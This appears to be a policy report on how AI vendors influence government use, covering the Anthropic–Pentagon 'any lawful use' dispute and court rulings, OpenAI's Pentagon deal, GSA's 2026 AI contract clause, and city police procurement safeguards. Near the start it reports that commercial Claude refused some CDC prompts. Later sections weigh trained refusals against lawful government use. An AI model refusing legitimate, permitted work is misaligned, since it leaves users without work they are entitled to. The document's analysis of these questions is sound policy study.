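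Technical limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

The military's version, Claude Gov, depends far more on the contract because Anthropic trains the model but has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Claude Gov's filter gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter a model or shut it down once the department has it.

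### The demand for "any lawful use"

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

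That autumn, while discussing Claude's use on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

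On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. His memo also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this instruction as covering filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms. GSA has since proposed a similar requirement for civilian agencies.

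The department's main worry was that a supplier might interfere in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had told the department it would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a company during an operation. But the call would have been for exceptions to the two prohibitions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in anything else.

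Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

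Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

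The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. The department made the designation formal on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft of the contract.

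The designation hurt Anthropic well beyond its military business. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that one of the company's lawyers told a court that by mid-March at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts.

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

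On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims in the California case. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to compel the company's services, or with the government's later talks about using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin also made clear that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

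On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law, which the majority read more broadly, as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the free-speech claim, because the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

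Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". This is compatible with Lin's findings, because Anthropic can't control a model the department already has but does decide how the next one will behave. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, which should reveal an obvious refusal, though perhaps not one that appears only in rare situations. Any company that trains models poses this risk, regardless of its contract terms.

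In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts. She would not have applied the law to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument about contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

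On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

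The designation therefore still stands under the 2018 law, while civilian agencies have gone back to buying from Anthropic. Immediately after Trump's order, GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. By October, the health department was planning to buy Claude without competition, and GSA had negotiated its new discount.

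### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It also named "red lines", or uses it would not allow. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists them as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk.

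Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to prevent some of the same uses but wrote their terms differently. Anthropic wanted outright prohibitions, while OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and refers to existing law and Pentagon policy for the limits. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Two prohibited uses | All lawful purposes, with references to existing law and policy |
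| Filters | Record risk scores but can't block anything | OpenAI runs them and can update them |
| Training | Anthropic trains each version; the department tests it before use | OpenAI provides only safety-trained models |
| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs the safety systems in the cloud |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says this setup lets the company independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026) points out that such control may restrict the military more in practice than the written prohibitions Anthropic wanted. OpenAI might be able to block a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic could only have complained about one if it found out.

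This seems to weaken the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If the danger is that a supplier could make its model stop working, a company that runs filters in its own cloud seems to pose a greater risk than one with no access at all. OpenAI, however, accepted the contract term, which fits the appeals court's finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing it but makes the technical risk look less important to the decision.

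OpenAI's power over its filters may also be weaker than it sounds. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked something that the "lawful purposes" clause allowed, and thinks Hegseth's memo suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would put up with OpenAI's safety systems because its models were the best, but expected at least one competitor to offer the military whatever it wanted.

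After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on social media by March 2. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman worries that the word "intentionally" could let the Pentagon argue that it had not intended any surveillance if a model produced information about particular Americans during a broader task. The public can't check how the rest of the contract deals with this, because OpenAI has not released the full text.

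### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that lawful military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief that the appeals court's docket lists in support of the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But Thayer objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure the product will work when they need it.

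This argument assumes that elected officials have in some sense approved any lawful use, and that the military can't plan around a supplier that might refuse. The second premise is strong when a company's filters could block the model's use during an operation, but much weaker when the company's only limit is a contract term, which can't itself stop the model from working.

Anthropic holds that a company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses, especially where the product is unreliable or the law is out of date. Anthropic has tested Claude and may know better than a general when Claude makes mistakes, so its warning about autonomous weapons is partly ordinary technical advice. It has no such expertise about how much surveillance Americans should accept, so there it relies on its freedom to choose what business it does and on the claim that somebody should hold back until lawmakers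 catch up.

The two sides disagree less about refusing to sell than their language suggests. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin and Thayer both accept that the parties may decline to do business with each other. As noted on the law blog Notice & Comment, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, it used a rarely invoked security law. Someone who thinks the government should set every limit on lawful use can still doubt that it needed to do more than switch suppliers.

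Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor way to decide what government may do with a model, whoever wins the negotiation. They bind only the parties that sign them, who can rewrite them without public debate. If the government uses a model in a way the contract forbids, the company usually has to wait months or years for a remedy. Cancelling the contract comes too late to prevent the use, and might not work at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

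Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and remain in force when the Pentagon switches from one to another. But Congress may take years, and the military is already using the models.

### A use without a statute

Suppose a military intelligence office buys phone-location records from data brokers. To look for spies, it asks a model to combine the records with public posts and profile every adult who lives near any of a dozen bases. The department's lawyers consider this lawful, and no statute specifically addresses it. The example is invented, but Anthropic worried about these conditions.

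Under an "any lawful use" clause, the work goes ahead. The office has a legitimate purpose and general authority to gather intelligence, and no agency could function if it needed a new statute for each new tool. But the claim that elected officials have approved the use is weak. Congress has not considered it, an official may have authorised it in secret, and voters can't punish a decision they don't know about. The department would also be the first to judge whether its own plan was lawful.

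Anthropic's prohibition would probably cover these profiles, although the department could argue that the people living near a dozen bases are too few for this to count as "mass" surveillance. Anthropic couldn't see what the office was doing, so the prohibition would depend on officials obeying it. Officials who obeyed it might use a different company's model instead. The prohibition would still have some value if it caused an argument that alerted Congress to the gap, as the real dispute may have done. But a supplier could also misuse its freedom to refuse, for instance by forbidding investigators from using its model to examine the AI industry.

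OpenAI's terms leave more to interpretation. Officials could say that a search for spies is not intentional domestic surveillance. A filter might still block the search, and OpenAI and the government would then have to settle which provision prevails, a question Tillipman raises.

Tillipman's answer, that Congress should decide, is the best one for the long run, but it leaves open what the office should do before Congress acts. In an article on contractors' rights, Tillipman partly fills that gap by arguing that the government's failure to secure transparency and audit rights matters more than the fight over vendor limits. An audit could at least reveal that the office was building the profiles, which Congress would need to know before it could regulate them. A supplier's refusal seems defensible as a stopgap if it is public and the government can buy elsewhere. It would be much less defensible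 as a permanent rule, or if every capable supplier imposed the same one.

### Back to the police suppliers

Anthropic's two limits clearly count as a supplier's influence under the test for undue influence given at the start, because the Pentagon would not have adopted them on its own. Flock's requirement that every police customer enter a case code for most searches counts too, so someone who objects to Anthropic's limits simply because a company set them should also object to Flock's case codes. The ACLU, which supported Anthropic in court, also cautiously welcomed Flock's shorter default for keeping data. Someone can consistently accept both companies' rules and still object to what Harris did with stingrays, but they need a reason other than that a company influenced a public body.

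Secrecy is the strongest reason. Tucson's promise to Harris kept information about stingrays from the public and the courts, while the Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms and could argue against them. Limits trained into a model are a harder case, because a buyer can read the contract and still not know about them. The Pentagon was right to care about such limits, whatever one thinks of its response.

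A supplier's self-interest is a less reliable guide to whether a rule helps the public. Anthropic's stand put a $200 million agreement at risk and led customers to ask to cancel, but it also helped take Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. A rule can suit the supplier and still help the public, as with Axon's audit logs. Self-interest is therefore mainly a reason to check the supplier's claims.

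It also matters how easily an agency can reject a supplier's rule. If the Post's report is accurate, the Pentagon already depended on Claude when it demanded new terms, so even an open limit may have been hard to refuse. But the Pentagon had other suppliers and gave itself six months to replace Claude. It could also threaten Anthropic with two federal laws, while a city has no comparable threat to use against Axon.

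## The 2026 federal contract clause on language models

On March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA published a draft contract clause about AI. The draft barred AI systems sold to the government from refusing requests because of their suppliers' policies. It also covered data, testing and the government's ability to leave a supplier. GSA revised the draft twice after companies, scholars and advocacy groups commented publicly. The final clause, 552.239-7001 in GSA's purchasing regulation, took effect on October 19.

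### How the clause became binding

Federal agencies normally change their purchasing rules through formal rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal and consider public comments before adopting it. A class deviation is a quicker way for an agency to depart from its written regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA's staff must follow the new text until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent. GSA had mentioned in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that a deviation might follow the comments.

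*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a formal rulemaking is still to come, with another comment period but no dates yet. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of commercial products, on November 6.

The clause turns White House policy into duties for suppliers. Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for buying AI, but they bind only agencies. M-25-22, from April 2025, directs agencies to guard against lock-in, for example by requiring that data and models be portable and prices transparent. It also requires contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, applies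 an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" to purchases of language models.

GSA issued the March draft under M-25-22, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The executive order behind M-26-04 still bound agencies in October 2026, which limited how much GSA could drop from the final clause.

### Which purchases it covers

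The final clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and the LLM receives or produces government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, AI agents and document tools among the examples. The clause doesn't apply if the government never uses the product's LLM, or if only the contractor uses an LLM, within its own business.

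The exception for contractors leaves a gap. Suppose a consulting firm puts an agency's files into its own chatbot to write a report for that agency. The agency is buying a report and does not use the chatbot, so the clause seems not to apply, even though an LLM has processed the agency's data. The contracting officer can close the gap by naming the tool in the contract, but has to know about it first. Other confidentiality rules may still protect the files.

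The March draft covered every kind of AI. The final clause excludes software without an LLM, so it would not apply to most licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors or fraud-detection systems like Michigan's, even if a federal agency bought them.

The clause also does not cover a police department's own contract with a supplier. A city that buys Draft One through Sourcewell, or negotiates with Axon directly, gets none of these terms unless it writes them in. However, federal law lets cities order some technology from GSA contracts. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA, which includes states and cities for those purchases. If the final definition is as broad, a city ordering Claude or ChatGPT through GSA could get the clause too, and would depend on its own staff or on GSA to enforce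 it.

### Whose terms apply, and whose data it is

The clause overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service from the supplier. That includes "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button, and "browse-wrap" terms, which supposedly bind anyone who uses a website. Fergusson had warned about state contracts that let a supplier change an agency's obligations by editing a web page. The clause would still take priority if a federal employee clicked "accept" on terms that allowed the supplier to train models on customers' prompts.

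This is probably the easiest provision to enforce, since a lawyer can compare the clause with the supplier's terms without technical skill. But it only helps where the clause has a rule of its own. If the supplier's terms limit the number of support calls and the clause doesn't mention support calls, there is no conflict to resolve.

The rules on data are harder to enforce. Under the March draft, the government would own everything its staff entered into an AI system, everything the system produced, and any customised version. The supplier could use the data to perform the contract and provide support, but not to train models for other customers or guide its marketing and strategy. The June draft kept government ownership and the ban on training, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. In the final clause, GSA excluded technical system information and the supplier's own background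 material from the outputs.

Counting outputs as government data fills a gap in agreements like NASPO's with Aisera, which clearly protected what an agency typed in but not what the AI inferred from it. But an agency can't see whether its prompts ended up in a training set. The March draft required suppliers to log every time a person viewed government data and to show the government those logs. The logs might reveal an employee snooping, but they could miss an automated training run. To find out, an agency would need the right to inspect the supplier's training records and someone able to understand them.

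Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, doubted that ownership was the right tool, because what a supplier learns from watching its customers is often not a separate thing that anyone can own or hand over. Tillipman preferred limits on use, backed by audit rights and portability, but granted that ownership has the advantage of requiring the supplier to show it had permission, so the government doesn't have to prove misuse.

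### What a supplier can learn from usage

To keep a service running, suppliers need some usage data, such as how often it crashes and how much computing power it consumes. But such data can also reveal what an agency is doing. Tillipman calls it "data dust" and compares having it to knowing which drawers someone opened in a room, and which they opened twice.

The March draft let suppliers keep technical data, such as token counts and processing times, as long as the data contained no "government usage context". It didn't define that phrase, so the limits of the exception were unclear. The final clause's definition covers a record that exists because the government used the LLM, if the record shows how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Several records can also meet the definition together even if none of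 them would alone.

An agency's investigators might send an LLM a few hundred requests a day. The supplier could learn almost nothing from a log entry with the time and length of one request. But it might see from two months of entries that one regional office tripled its use of document analysis in a single week, and guess that a large investigation had begun. The final definition counts the combined records as usage context, but not the single entry.

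The definition addresses a commercial problem as well as a security one. A supplier that knows which tasks an agency is struggling with can tailor its next product and bid to them, while rivals have to guess. Enforcement would be difficult because the agency usually doesn't know which records the supplier has combined. An agency could start by asking which usage reports the supplier's sales staff can see.

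### Leaving a supplier and testing its model

The March draft required open formats and tools that let agencies export all their data, including conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases. The exported data had to keep enough structure to be rebuilt in another system. The final wording may differ, but a term like this would have helped the New York police when they left Palantir.

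An agency can best enforce such a right by using it early. It could export a sample in the first month and try loading it into a rival's product, while the supplier still wants to please its new customer. Even a perfect export wouldn't remove behavioral dependence, though. The health department bought more Claude without competition to preserve continuity, a need that no export format would have met.

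Tillipman strongly supports exit rights but objected to another part of the March draft, a ban on proprietary technology that creates dependence on a supplier. In Tillipman's view, the ban went beyond letting the government leave a supplier and began to control how a company builds its product.

The government may also test the model with its own automated assessments, covering bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. City employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues often could not get basic accuracy figures from suppliers, and this right would let a buyer produce its own. To use it, an agency needs test questions drawn from its real work, correct answers to compare with the model's, and staff to rerun the tests when the model changes.

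Under the March draft, suppliers had to provide the tools for such tests, while the government could keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy stops suppliers from tuning a model to the test, but a supplier could also lose business over a result it can't check, so Tillipman recommended defined criteria and a process for fixing problems. GSA moved away from that approach in its suspension terms. The government may now suspend an LLM "at any time", whereas the earlier drafts let a suspension last until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems.

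Testing a new model is most useful before it replaces the old one. The March draft required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer both models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer.

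### Two deadlines for bad news

Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any "material change that materially increases" bias in a model's outputs, weakens its safety guardrails, or makes it less truthful or less capable. Otherwise, an agency that has approved an LLM for a task would have no reason to reassess it after an unannounced update.

The supplier has to judge twice whether something is material, and in the March draft the seven-day period began only once the supplier had identified the change. An agency that relies on the notice alone will therefore miss any decline that the supplier overlooks or considers minor. It could catch some of these declines by asking the model the same questions every week and comparing the scores. The provision also may not require notice of a new feature that doesn't make the outputs worse, such as a meeting recorder that works perfectly.

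A contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. The March draft had set the same deadline for reporting security incidents, which is narrower because a company can misuse data without anyone breaking into its systems. Flock's late admission about out-of-state access to California cameras shows why a deadline matters, although the clause wouldn't cover those cameras.

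Self-reporting works only if hiding a violation is riskier than admitting it. The False Claims Act may make hiding riskier, since it lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that make false claims for payment and rewards whistleblowers. Tillipman described the law as a danger to suppliers, particularly small ones that agree to duties they can't verify. Holding a contractor liable is fair only if it controls what it has promised.

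### Duties for the rest of the supply chain

Many companies that sell AI to government build on another company's model. Even a good contract with a small software firm could leave the government with no rights over the company that processes its data. Flow-down addresses this by requiring the main contractor to pass some of its duties on to its subcontractors.

The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed its AI, even those that were not its subcontractors. Tillipman called this a "David and Goliath problem". A small firm selling a document tool built on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even if its only connection to Anthropic was a standard online agreement.

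In June, GSA instead assigned duties to four roles in the supply chain, including developers and operators of LLMs. The final clause drops those role definitions and passes duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM and handle government data. The contractor must collect attestations from them and document its checks. Wiley describes the standard as "best efforts to conduct due diligence", which sounds weaker than a duty to conduct it, but Will presents "best efforts" as the more demanding term. Contracting officers will have to decide how much diligence is enough.

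The small firm still has a problem, though a smaller one than before. If its tool sends prompts to Anthropic, Anthropic handles government data, so the firm would probably still have to get Anthropic to accept the duties. A large model company might accept them just once, for all its government resellers. If it refused, the firm could struggle to sell the tool through GSA, however well the firm itself behaved.

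### When the government cancels

If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failures, the supplier may have to pay part of the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the affected order's value. Without this rule, an agency might keep a bad system because it can't afford to remove it.

If an order is worth $400,000 and shutting the system down costs $250,000, the supplier would owe at most $100,000 and the agency would pay at least $150,000. The cap protects a small company from owing more than the order was worth, but the cost of removing a system can be very different from its price. For a $1 order, the price in GSA's first deals for ChatGPT and Claude, the cap would be 25 cents. To claim any payment, an agency would need records of both the failure and the costs.

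### Three versions compared

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI | LLMs that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Products with an LLM as a material feature, including document tools |
| Vendor refusals | No refusals based on the supplier's own policies | Narrower licence for the government | Will's summary mentions no ban |
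| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to follow listed principles | Term and ban on partisan judgments still present | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective; some documentation remains |
| Open models | No exemption; ban on foreign AI | Screening for foreign control replaces the ban | Foreign-control duties need not flow down for fully open models or open-source components |
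| Subcontractors | Contractor responsible for all AI providers | Duties follow four roles | Duties follow subcontractors that handle government data |
| Shutdown costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. Researchers can only infer which comments influenced the clause by comparing its versions with the comments, and a match doesn't prove that a comment caused a change. Still, this is much better evidence than exists for most of the police policies discussed earlier, where nobody published the drafts.

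### Refusals and ideology

The ban on refusals would have given civilian agencies something close to the "any lawful use" terms the Pentagon wanted. The March draft granted a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" but did not require suppliers to retrain their models. It therefore would have weakened contractual limits on use and the filters around a model more than refusals that come from training.

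Tillipman pointed out that removing a model's refusals could conflict with the draft's own requirement that the system be truthful. Companies often block medical or legal questions because their models might give confident but wrong answers. Other refusals merely protect a company's reputation, and the draft did not distinguish between the two kinds. It also required suppliers to report weaker guardrails, which implies that guardrails are worth having.

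By June, GSA had narrowed the licence, and the Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, welcomed the change (PSC, 2026). One article about the final clause doesn't mention the ban on refusals, but that doesn't prove GSA removed it. If GSA did remove it, the change fixed an inconsistency and gave suppliers back some control over what their models do.

The record is clearer for the "unbiased AI principles". The March draft required AI to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another trade association, objected that some contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

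The EFF, EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had nothing to sell, also objected to the principles in a joint letter. When most of the language was removed, Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah," as reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT also considered the result less open to political abuse.

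Suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, doesn't know exactly what that means. An official who disliked a model's answers could use the phrase and the new power to suspend at any time to pressure its supplier.

### Open models and the companies behind them

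GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and several of the largest companies focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, but not its training code and data. A contractor can run the model on its own servers, so the developer never sees what customers type.

Nvidia, whose chips companies use to run these models, said the June draft would not work for them because it put duties on a model's developer, who might have no relationship with the government and no way to comply. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer. GSA's final flow-down rule takes almost exactly this approach. Microsoft shared the concern, and both companies had signed a July letter from more than 230 companies arguing that open models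 help users avoid lock-in.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it was right that making a developer responsible for data it never receives does not protect that data. PSC had also called these duties unworkable, and an engineer with no stake would probably have agreed.

GSA still requires contractors to pass the foreign-control requirements down to developers of open-weight models, but it exempts fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and data. One reason to treat them differently is that outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was trained. It is less clear how a contractor would pass a requirement down to a developer it has no contract with.

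Palantir objected that a platform provider should not have to answer for other companies' models, and called the opposite view "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". It also urged GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, arguing that the agency lacked the authority to impose it. GSA went ahead and kept the main contractor responsible for implementing the clause. That seems the better choice, because a platform company can usually decide which models it offers, while the agency might have no contract with a model's developer.

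### Repairs and concessions

The definition of usage context follows Tillipman's advice more closely than any other change. At a GSA listening session in July, Tillipman proposed asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record showed it. The final definition uses nearly the same criteria. It also helps suppliers by making it clearer which technical data they may keep, but it came from an academic and fixed a gap that had made the March draft hard to apply.

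GSA also improved its rule on foreign AI. OMB's memoranda express a preference for American products, but the March draft banned any foreign component. Tillipman asked whether a model would count as American if a US company had trained it on data processed overseas. In June, GSA replaced the ban with screening for foreign control, which is easier to apply to products with parts from many countries.

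Other changes mainly helped suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several from June, including the cap on shutdown costs, a chance to correct a breach before termination, and a trade-secret exception to the duty to provide documents. The chance to correct a breach is fair, but the trade-secret exception is more troubling because suppliers have often claimed secrecy for basic facts about their products, such as their accuracy.

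The narrower scope is harder to classify. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) was right to call the March draft overly broad, because a single set of rules for chatbots, image recognition and autonomous systems would have fitted some of them badly. But GSA did not write separate rules for the AI it left out, so for those products the change only removed protections.

Suppliers lost some arguments as well. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, the June draft exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors. The final clause, however, expressly covers document and productivity tools. This matters because agencies often acquire AI as a new feature in software they already use. PSC had asked for a phased start, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA updated its memo. The Alliance for Digital Innovation,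 a technology trade group, still thinks several parts could keep companies out of the government market, and the formal rulemaking will give it another chance to seek changes.

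## Safeguards that keep state and local oversight independent

A city can copy the federal clause's rules on data use, exports and notice of changes into its own contracts. Covington, Kentucky, wrote its own conditions. In August 2026, the city's consent agenda included a ten-year Axon contract worth just over $6 million. LINK nky, a local news outlet, reported that Police Chief Justin Wietholter defended about half the cost as money to maintain services the police already had. The old contract was due to end on September 30.

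After residents objected, the commissioners postponed the vote. On September 8, at a meeting that lasted more than four hours, they unanimously approved the contract with changes. The table compares those changes, as LINK nky (2026) reported them, with the safeguards that would counter each channel of vendor influence.

| Channel | Safeguard | Who must enforce it | Main cost | Covington's version |
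|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A price for each product; a vote on each new AI function | Purchasing staff and council | Part of the discount | No automatic software upgrades |
| Data | Tested export; encryption keys held by the agency; local processing | IT staff | Staff time; some cloud features | No AI training on city data |
| Product design | Required logs; AI drafts kept | Police supervisors and prosecutors | Storage and review | AI drafts kept |
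| Policy drafting | Use policy adopted before purchase; vendor's text disclosed | Council and city attorney | Delay | None reported |
| Contract terms | Short terms; independent test before renewal | Contract manager and outside tester | Higher prices; testing fees | One year, with an option for nine more; no independent test reported |

Covington also removed Axon's mobile licence-plate readers from the deal, banned pole-mounted ones, and required a public web page about the new drone's flights. The police must report on their use of the technology every 30 days. Elected officials therefore get regular information, but from the department they are supposed to oversee.

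The change to the contract's length is harder to judge. WVXU's *Covington will get AI, tasers and a drone from Axon* (2026) still called it a ten-year contract. Both descriptions could be right, depending on how the contract renews. If the commissioners must vote to renew it each year, they can drop the AI after the first year. If it renews automatically unless they object, it is close to the deal residents opposed.

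Jim Johnson, who had worked on Covington's AI policy, told the commissioners that the contract contained none of the language that policy required. If that's right, the city already had a safeguard and didn't use it. Granger (2026) reported in *Covington residents ask for greater clarity on new Axon contract, guardrails* that residents were still asking for clarity two weeks after the vote. The city had posted the contract online by October 29, according to LINK nky's *Here's how you can read the new Covington Axon contract* (2026).

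### Separate prices and separate votes

The simplest protection against bundling is to ask for a second quote without the AI. Purchasing staff can reject any offer that lacks this second quote. Asking costs the city almost nothing, and the council can compare the two quotes to see what it would pay for the AI. The city loses part of the discount only if it buys less than the whole bundle.

A single vote on the original contract isn't enough, because contracts grow. Baltimore approved an Axon contract for $11.7 million in 2016, and seven amendments raised it to $37.7 million, according to Baltimore Brew (2026). The additions were mainly more cameras and Tasers and a cloud system for storing footage, so they had a price that someone could question, but a new AI tool added to an existing subscription may not.

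Austin, Texas, addressed that gap with a rule based on use instead of spending. In February 2026, its council ordered staff to draft an ordinance on surveillance technology. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), the resolution that set the ordinance's minimum contents, requires a department to get council approval to use even its existing technology in a way the council hasn't approved, or to accept donations or grants for surveillance outside the yearly budget. A free trial like the one in Los Angeles would presumably have needed council approval.

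Austin's council passed the ordinance 10–0 in April, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks its votes. But the resolution exempts evidence-management systems, records systems and standard business software. Police get report-writing and evidence-summarising AI through these products. If the final ordinance kept the exemptions, the council might never vote on report-writing AI such as Draft One, even though it will vote on a new use for a camera.

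Covington's refusal of automatic upgrades covers all software, including security fixes. A better clause would allow security fixes but block new functions until the city accepts them. The supplier would have to separate the two, which is probably often possible, since Axon has settings for individual AI features.

The effect of these measures on what councils buy is unknown. Little Rock's separate item for its 911 tool shows that a separate vote is practical, but the city might have bought the tool anyway as part of a bundle.

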